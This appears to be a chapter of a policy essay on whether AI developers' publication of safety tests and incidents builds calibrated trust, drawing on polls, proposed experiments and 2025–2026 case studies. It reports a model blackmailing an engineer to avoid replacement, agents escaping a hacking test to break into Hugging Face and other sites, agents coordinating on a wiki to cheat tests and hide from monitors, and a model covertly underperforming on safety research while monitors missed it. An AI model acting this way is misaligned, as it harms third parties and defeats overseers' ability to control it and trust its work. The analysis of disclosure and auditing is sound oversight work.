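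In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon could improve this rate by operating better or by avoiding patients who were sicker than the adjustment allowed for. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. It found that the report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals but also made providers more selective about whom they treated. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, and better adjustment for risk might have reduced the harm.

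An agent company could improve its record in the same way. In the earlier example, nearly all of the travel agent's wrong dates involved flights that land after midnight. If the company programmes the agent to refuse those flights, the published error rate will fall almost to zero, even though the agent reads timetables no better than before. Refusing may well be the right policy, since a traveller can book the flight herself more easily than a patient can find another surgeon. But the company should also publish how often the agent refuses, or the agent will look more skilled than it is.

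### What polls can and can't show

In a Verasight poll of June 2026, 89% of respondents supported making companies disclose their safety tests. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% chose independent experts to carry out such tests. When Scharowski et al. asked Swiss respondents who should be responsible for awarding a label, 49% named the government, 37% named non-governmental organisations, and only 5% named a company.

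Support for publication in polls does not show that disclosure raises trust. People who distrust AI companies have an especially good reason to want the companies' test results published, and may trust them even less after reading the results. Others may not intend to read the reports but want researchers and regulators to have them, which is a good reason to support publication but doesn't predict a change in their own trust. Supporting a rule in a poll also takes almost no effort, whereas reading a system card takes an evening.

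Asking people directly how disclosure would affect them doesn't solve the problem, because they may predict their own reactions badly. In the Swiss survey, 71% said that a label would make them readier to accept what an AI decided or recommended. Yet Wischnewski and colleagues found no general effect when they tested seals. Their participants wanted verification of AI systems more than any other kind of assurance, although they understood it least. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of experienced robo-advisor users called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser, but in their own experiment neither certification nor proof raised trust. These studies involved different people and products, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that demand for a type of evidence doesn't reliably predict its effect.

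A larger sample would make a survey more precise, but asking people what they want would still not show how they respond when they get it. Anthropic has surveyed 51,993 Americans, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. A pollster could learn more by showing a random half of the sample a real test result and then asking everyone which tasks they would leave to the agent.

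### An experiment with real reports

A more decisive experiment would use working agents whose error rates the researchers knew. They could build two versions of the travel agent, one that gets 1% of bookings wrong and one that gets 10% wrong, and confirm both rates in thousands of trial bookings. Each participant would use one version, chosen at random, to book a series of trips with money the researchers provide. Checking a booking would cost the participant $1, and an uncaught error would cost $20.

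If *p* is the chance of an error and a check always finds it, checking pays when

*p* × $20 > $1, or *p* > 5%.

A well-informed participant would check every booking by the careless agent and none by the careful one, so the researchers would have a correct answer to compare with people's behaviour.

They would also randomise what participants learn about their agent before they start:

- nothing at all
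- a notice that a standard test exists and that the company has not published its result
- an official-looking safety report with no figures in it
- the company's real test results and monitoring record
- the same results and record, confirmed by an outside laboratory

Comparing the first two groups would show how people interpret a lack of disclosure. The third group would show how much of the effect comes from appearance alone, and the last two would show what outside checking adds. The hypothetical results below illustrate why average trust would be the wrong measure of success.

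| Information | Leave the careful agent unchecked | Leave the careless agent unchecked | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Report without figures | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| Confirmed results | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

The report without figures raises reliance by 15 points but doesn't help people choose between agents. The confirmed results leave average reliance unchanged but shift it toward the more trustworthy agent. The gap in the last column measures calibration, and the main question would be how much each kind of information widens it.

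Such an experiment is affordable. Suppose the researchers count how many participants leave their first booking unchecked, with *n* people in each group. Estimating a change in the gap involves four groups, and its standard error is at most 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, they would need

*n* = (2.8 / 0.10)² = 784.

With five kinds of information and two agents, the experiment would need ten groups and 7,840 people in total. Li and Aral recruited 4,993 people and paid each of them $2.40. Using all of each person's bookings would reduce the number of people needed. The researchers should also ask separately about trust in the agent and trust in the company.

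Laboratory experiments can't reproduce the habits people form over months. The travel company could study these habits by showing its monitoring record to a random half of its new customers and comparing how often each half approves overnight flights by hand. It should also count how many customers open the record, because even a record that influences everyone who reads it will have little overall effect if only 2% of customers open it.

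Neither experiment would show whether publication makes companies build safer agents. To test that, an online marketplace that sells many companies' agents could require a random half of those companies to publish standard results. An outside laboratory would test all the agents before the rule took effect and again a year later, using tasks the companies had not seen. It would count the tasks each agent refused as well as those it got wrong.

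## Companies that published or withheld bad news

Nobody has run those experiments, but companies have had to decide whether to publish real bad news. They faced pressures that a laboratory can't reproduce. OpenAI, for example, was preparing for a possible stock market listing when its agents broke into another company.

### Blackmail in a staged test

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that attracted the most attention. Anthropic's testers placed the model in a fictional company, where emails revealed that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. In another test the model reported its users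 to the authorities for conduct it judged unethical.

Anthropic found both behaviours itself and published them at launch, before any outsider had reported them, and neither had a real victim. Although this was relatively mild bad news, many people on social media attacked the company for what they called the model's "ratting", and some argued that the results would make users distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Anthropic had also launched the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, but some critics found them insufficient.

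Some loss of trust may have been reasonable, but customers had little basis for deciding how much. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only accept being replaced or manipulate someone, so the result was weak evidence of how often an assistant would threaten a real employer. It also didn't show that rival models were safer. In tests Anthropic published the following month, models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail. A customer who switched to a competitor because of the headlines probably gained nothing, and the competitor benefited from not having published a similar test.

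Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to disclose less. That is plausible, but her examples came before the backlash. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber hoped for the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which openness puts pressure on every developer. Goldman also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that specialists like himself are the people who need such information. Anthropic's card worked well for them, regardless of its effect on the company's reputation.

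### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in publicly.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had broken in and reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. The company published it on 16 July, three days after the break-in ended. It admitted that it didn't know which model had powered the agent and hadn't finished checking whether the incident affected customers' data. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. In the comments, several users thanked the company or compared the story to the Terminator films, and one asked how to be notified of future incidents.

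On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It described the findings as preliminary and promised to investigate further. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Gold's CNN article, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*, reported that the two companies had noticed the problem separately. That was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the break-in while it was happening.

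*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reported that OpenAI recognised its responsibility only after Hugging Face's announcement, citing people familiar with the investigation. By then, at least a week had passed since the agent first behaved worryingly. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

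OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026 and nearly 40 pages long, lets readers check most of what is in dispute.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. | Nothing |
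| 5 July | Responders found that an internal system was compromised and took it offline. Hacking tests resumed two days later. | Nothing |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. | An unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. | No change |
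| 20 July | Staff found evidence of the link and told Hugging Face. | No change |
| 21 July | The investigation continued. | OpenAI's models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. | OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. |

Reuters was therefore right on the main point. It seems to have wrongly reported that the companies first communicated around 20 July, although the earlier contact was only a customer's enquiry. Its phrase "at least a week" was also cautious, since one of OpenAI's teams had seen related behaviour about eight weeks before the company made the connection. OpenAI could have corrected the specific errors in July, but it issued a general denial, which gave readers no way to tell which parts of the story to doubt.

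The dates also make it harder to say what OpenAI as a company knew. According to the technical report, an internal team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders handling the incident in early July did not understand their significance. A company can fail to disclose a warning because it wants to hide it or because the warning never reaches anyone who would recognise it. Outsiders get no warning either way, but a company would fix the two problems differently.

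OpenAI released the details gradually. On 28 July it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to sell. Fortune (2026) contrasted this seven-point update with the 23-page account that Hugging Face published alongside it, though OpenAI had contributed to the longer document. A few days earlier, Fortune had reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. The promised technical report had no publication date at that point.

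Five weeks is not unusually long for a technical investigation, and the August report contained admissions that damaged OpenAI. In a post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the wording in the technical report was "could have". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, led with the stronger point that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

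OpenAI also brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their own report, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, explains that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned" about the limited scope.

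### What outsiders found afterwards

On 4 September Seetharaman and Satter reported another incident for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, and had used it to exchange messages, including advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Researchers from Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

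Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Four people said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also argued that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so didn't belong in the August report.

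That argument explains why the wiki was missing from one report, but not why OpenAI hadn't disclosed it anywhere else. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared but didn't say when it had learned of it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the deadlines OpenAI had accepted in Europe cover security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. The lack of a standard does make disclosure harder, but OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki without one during the summer, when it published several statements about runaway agents.

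Officials responded mainly by asking what else had not been disclosed. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had asked OpenAI after the July incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If the Commission had the report before Reuters published, a regulator knew before the public did. That would be less serious withholding than telling nobody, but it is impossible to judge whether this happened without the date.

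On 9 September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites, and noted that outside researchers, not the companies, were uncovering the full scale of the problem. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story of 17 September, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of that day. Its August report does describe an agent using someone's Hugging Face token that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the activity went further. Neither side found evidence that the May activity was part of the July break-in.

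These omissions had different causes. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI knew about the wiki and withheld it. Two people familiar with an incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages, said that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role only when Nightingale found it. On 13 May, OpenAI seems to have known part of what happened and published that part. All three looked much the same to the public because each time an outsider found something and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards. A company that monitors poorly can therefore get a reputation for secrecy, and one that hides problems can claim it didn't know about them.

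### Anthropic searches its own records

One clear benefit of OpenAI's statement of 21 July was that Anthropic began checking two days later whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The earliest incidents were in April.

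Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, identified the incidents on the second and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could contact had not noticed anything. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

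This disclosure is more useful than a bare count because it includes the number of runs. Anthropic reasonably left out the names of the three organisations. It also left out most of the transcripts, which it hoped to release later. It promised one lightly edited transcript within a week and said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

Anthropic interpreted its incidents more favourably than the facts it published supported. It listed several differences from OpenAI's incident, including that it had found the problem through a "proactive review", but that review followed a rival's announcement and came about three months after the first incident. Anthropic also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because it had wrongly told Claude in its instructions that the test had no internet access. That is a fair point about much of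 what happened, but Anthropic also reports that in all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system was real, and that no run stopped because of this. Because Anthropic published that detail, readers could reject its conclusion.

In Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk, said of both companies, "It seems like they weren't even looking." Anthropic had admitted that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner. The company may deserve credit for honesty, but its disclosure may also give customers a good reason to trust its past monitoring less.

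### A cancelled release and a model that worked less hard

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

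Giving up a planned release costs money, so the decision is stronger evidence of caution than a statement would be. It is weaker evidence of how strict the standards are, because a reader would need to know the threshold and how far the model fell short of it. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism that September, which gave it more reason to avoid another failure and to be seen as cautious. It had released GPT-6 Astra that month despite the monitoring problem it had disclosed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

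OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November, reported bad news about a model already in use. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when it helped with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model similar programming tasks, describing them either as safety research or as work on improving AI abilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as improving abilities, without saying that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no such gap. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the research, and OpenAI acknowledged that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

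OpenAI also admitted that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour. This may be the most valuable admission in the report, because it affects how people should read everything else the company publishes from those monitors. OpenAI also said it had not found the exact cause, which made its account look less impressive but more useful to other researchers.

GPT-6 Astra had been public for about two months at the time of this disclosure. Whether the disclosure was prompt depends on when staff first noticed the problem. Those two months could matter to a travel company that built its agent on the model. The tests concerned safety research, but a model that conceals poor work in one setting deserves closer checking in others.

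### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise disclosed the accident but left out the dragging.

Cruise's first press statement described the other driver's role and the robotaxi's hard braking. By the next morning many people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but the company kept giving reporters the same statement. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known before Cruise met with regulators on 3 October. In those meetings staff played or tried to play the full video, partly over bad internet connections. They didn't point out the dragging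 because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and that the cars were not safe for public use. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country that week, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

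The crash began with a human driver's mistake, so Cruise might have kept some goodwill if it had given a complete account on 3 October, though it would still have had a difficult safety problem. Instead, officials had to ask what else the company had left out. The comparison with AI developers is limited because Cruise needed a permit to operate, which California could revoke. No agency had an equally simple way to punish OpenAI for its silence about the wiki.

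### Prompt, late and forced disclosure

These cases are easier to compare if one separates the time a company took to discover a problem from the time it then took to publish it. Discovery time depends mostly on monitoring, while publication time depends mostly on candour. The intervals below are approximate.

| Event | Time to discovery | Time from discovery to publication | Who made it public |
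|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test, Anthropic | Found in testing | Published at launch | Anthropic |
| Break-in, from Hugging Face's side | Two days | Three days | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in | Nine days | One day | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's first warning signs | Two weeks | Three months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Up to three months | Six days | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Not known | Weeks, according to Reuters' sources | Nightingale and Reuters |
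| Cruise's dragging of the pedestrian | Hours | Three weeks | California regulators |

Prompt disclosure helps affected people protect themselves, whether or not it builds trust. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens within days. The organisations that Claude had broken into could do nothing for up to three months, and Anthropic's quick announcement could not make up for that delay. A company might truthfully say that it published within a week of finding a problem, even if it had failed to look for months.

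Speed is also weaker evidence of honesty when a company can't realistically stay silent. OpenAI published a day after finding the link to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation and would very likely have identified OpenAI anyway. Anthropic had more opportunity to stay quiet, since neither of the victims it reached had noticed, but it had to warn the victims, any of whom could have told a reporter.

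Late disclosure can be justified when a company needs time to fix a flaw that attackers could use or to find out what happened, but neither reason requires it to hide that an incident occurred. Hugging Face published while it still didn't know who was responsible, and OpenAI's first statement was useful to Anthropic even though it left out most of the technical detail. After a leak, the travel company could do the same: tell customers on the first day that someone had taken passport numbers, and explain later how many and why.

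Forced disclosure also damages trust by changing how people read a company's earlier statements. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. The German wiki case doesn't necessarily contradict that statement, but anyone who had been reassured by it had reason to feel misled in September. When the company next makes a similar statement, careful readers will look for what it leaves out.

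### Why the cases can't show an effect on trust

In each of these cases, the public learned about the bad event and the company's conduct together. Suppose the travel company announces a leak, and the share of customers willing to let its agent pay falls from 60% to 45%. The leak alone might have lowered the share by 20 points, and the company's honesty might have raised it by five. Or the leak might have lowered it by ten points, and the announcement by another five because it reached customers who would never have heard the news. To separate the two effects, someone would have to know how the same customers would have reacted if a newspaper had revealed the leak.

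Comparing companies doesn't show whether disclosure builds trust. OpenAI's July incident involved a more extensive attack than Anthropic's, and OpenAI disclosed it first, when the idea of such an attack was still shocking. OpenAI also had more incidents, a new model that was harder to monitor, and employees who talked to reporters. If people trusted Anthropic more that autumn, any of these differences could be the reason. The reactions that journalists recorded came mainly from politicians, researchers and executives, who aren't typical customers. The Verasight poll on disclosing safety tests took place before the break-in.

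Cruise's case comes closest to separating the effect of the omission from the effect of the crash, because federal authorities penalized the company for its reporting and not for the crash. The penalties totaled $2 million, which was trivial compared with the loss of its permits. But California cited both unsafe cars and misrepresentation when it suspended the permits, so nobody can say how much of that loss was due to the omission. The penalties also reflect officials' judgment of Cruise, so they don't show whether passengers would have ridden in its cars again.

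The other difficulty is that companies that successfully conceal bad news leave no case to study. Portfolio.hu's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) describes an intrusion at OpenAI. The company's leaders told staff and the board in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had not taken customers' or partners' data and they saw no threat to national security. The public heard about it more than a year later through two people who knew the details. If those two had kept quiet, the intrusion would be missing from any list like this one.

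A small calculation shows how misleading such lists can be. Suppose prompt disclosure costs a company 10 points of trust, and exposure after an attempt to hide the event costs 40. If 100 companies hide similar events and outsiders expose 20 of them, every concealment that the public knows about will have cost four times as much as honesty. Commentators will conclude that hiding bad news never pays. But the other 80 companies lost nothing, so the average cost of hiding was

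(20 × 40) / 100 = 8 points,

which is less than the 10 points that honesty would have cost. In general, if *q* is the chance of exposure, a company interested only in its reputation does better by hiding the event whenever 40*q* is less than 10, or *q* is below 25%.

The chance of exposure probably varies greatly with the kind of event. Nightingale could find the wiki because the agents had written on a public website that recorded its edits. An agent that misbehaves inside its maker's own network leaves nothing for outsiders to find. In late July, according to Reuters, OpenAI had discovered further escapes that one source believed had stayed within its network, and the public learned of them only because people talked. In the example, raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 30% would raise the average loss from hiding to 12 points and make honesty the less damaging choice, even if customers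 became no more forgiving of companies that confess.

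## Public evidence compared with confidential review

An auditor with access to a developer's own network might find agent misbehaviour that journalists and independent researchers can't see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't produce calibrated trust in the most advanced systems, because much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 proposal for verifiable claims, is not opposed to openness. With confidential review, however, customers don't see the evidence, so they have to trust the auditor as well as the company.

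### What outsiders can do with published evidence

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of a series on the dangers from its models. Most news coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from very low to low. The report also disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. This attracted less attention, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that it was the real news. A confidential reviewer might have noticed the lapse too, but a company has few such reviewers and usually chooses them, while a published report also reaches readers the company didn't choose.

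Publication also lets customers compare developers before choosing one, while reviewers with special access may avoid making such comparisons. In early 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the reviewers tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies, and that their work depends on good relations with those companies.

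People can also hold a company to a published statement later. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosures give outsiders a record they can use to check a company's later claims and conduct. People can also protect themselves only from problems they know about. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens because they knew there was a problem. If only an auditor knows that the travel agent mishandles flights landing after midnight, customers will keep using it to book those flights until the company fixes the problem.

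Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In his article *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the August one a moderately positive surprise because Anthropic had revealed mistakes it didn't have to reveal. He added the condition that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones, which outsiders cannot verify by reading what it publishes.

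### Objections to publication

Published evidence can help attackers. If the travel company announces that its filter misses instructions hidden in photo captions, attackers will hide instructions there. They learn much less if it announces only that 4% of all attacks succeed. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction between training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe without revealing a specific weakness, and safeguards such as monitors, whose details could show an attacker how to get past them. Even percentages alone carry some risk, since attackers can use them to choose which agent to try first. But attackers can also find that out by testing the agents themselves, which most customers can't do.

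Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold evidence about agents, because a count of wrong bookings doesn't reveal how an agent was built. The objection is more serious when the evidence concerns how a developer builds its models, but even then a short delay may be enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer tell auditors and regulators at once how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else later. Outsiders can also check claims of secrecy. In March 2026, METR reviewed five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's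 understanding of the risk.

Disclosure could also make companies race. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish a normalised summary, or show the figures only to reviewers and regulators where even a summary might speed up the race. They also describe how a company with weak safeguards could point to a competitor with weaker ones and do nothing. But a company that publishes good practice can also put pressure on others to match it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The objection hardly applies to the travel company, because publishing how often its agent books the wrong night gives no one a reason to build a more dangerous model.

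If companies have seen a test, they can train their agents to pass it. That is a reason to keep the test items private, as Gray Swan does, but it does little to justify withholding the scores. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect those measures from gaming. An auditor could publish its method and a few retired test items, and have a second auditor check the live items for flaws.

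The legal objection is harder to answer. If a customer's passport number leaks, her lawyer could use the published 4% to show that the travel company knew its filter was imperfect. For her, that is one of the benefits of publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, limited so that they don't leave a gap in liability. These would protect auditors more than the companies they audit. A law requiring every company to publish would still leave an honest company open to lawsuits, but no more open than its competitors.

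People may also misread what companies publish. Staff at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same article reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader who saw only the productivity figure would have badly overestimated how much faster the models were improving. It helps to have an expert explain the figures and to publish the denominator and source of each one. Withholding the figures doesn't prevent misreading, because people then form opinions from leaks and advertisements.

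The objection that should worry supporters of publication most is that companies may test less if they must publish the results. Suppose the travel company is considering a $100,000 test of whether its agent leaks passport numbers. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the test will reveal a serious flaw. Finding the flaw before an attacker does would save the company $3 million, but publishing it would cost $5 million in lost sales. If the result stays private, the test is worth

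0.20 × $3 million − $0.1 million = $0.5 million,

and the company runs it. If the company must publish immediately, the test is worth

0.20 × ($3 million − $5 million) − $0.1 million = −$0.5 million,

and the company would rather not know. Now suppose it may fix the flaw before it publishes, which reduces the lost sales to $2 million. The test is worth $0.1 million, so the company runs it after all. A short delay can therefore produce more safety testing than either immediate publication or, perhaps, a rule that companies will try to avoid. The other solution is to require the test itself, so that the company can't choose ignorance.

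### Access and levels of assurance

A confidential review starts with an agreement about what the reviewer may see. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors of the most advanced developers access to models' inner workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Some documents would go only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material for the auditors if it is too sensitive even for those conditions.

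The reviewer must then protect the confidential information it receives. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are necessary because a reviewer that works with several developers is an attractive target. According to METR's *Updates* page, attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

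Reviews vary greatly in depth, and an announcement that an agent has "passed an independent audit" does not show how deep the review went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all advanced developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now.

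Under a loose reading of the levels, an AAL-1 auditor of the travel company might attack the agent and read the logs the company supplies. An AAL-2 auditor would choose which logs to read, interview the engineers and ask who can switch off the payment approval. Neither could be sure that the company hadn't kept a second set of logs. Even a good result is therefore reliable only if the company is honest, and a customer needs other evidence of that.

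Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the travel company switches to a new model, the audit seal on its website should disappear the same day. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automatic monitoring of the parts that change every week.

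### Independence, payment and the right to publish

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them depend less on the companies they examine.

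METR partly avoids the problem. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its reviews, although developers give it free access to their models, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, published by Boston 25 News. But METR can't do its work without access from developers, and it is open about the effects of this dependence. In its review of four companies, it pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These are sensible editorial standards, but an organisation that needed nothing from the companies might have applied them differently.

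A reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its access. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. In the four-company review, the companies could not veto the final report, but they could still remove non-public information about themselves. They could also withdraw silently until they had approved such information for the report.

Silent withdrawal can distort the results badly. Suppose ten companies join a review and four of them have serious problems. If three of those four withdraw, the report covers seven companies, and the share with serious problems falls from 40% to 14%. Readers could correct for this if they knew that three companies had left, but in a review like METR's they wouldn't know. A better contract would let a company leave but require the reviewer to announce that it had.

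On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still require limited redactions, for example of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work. This is a large improvement on the earlier terms, provided the redactions are in fact limited.

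### After a bad finding

Finding a fault is of little use unless someone acts on it, and in the simplest case the company fixes it. METR and Redwood Research each lent an employee to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks in 2026, and the two found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had earlier spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring, with a similar result. A published detection rate would not have revealed faults like these, and both companies had a strong interest in learning about them.

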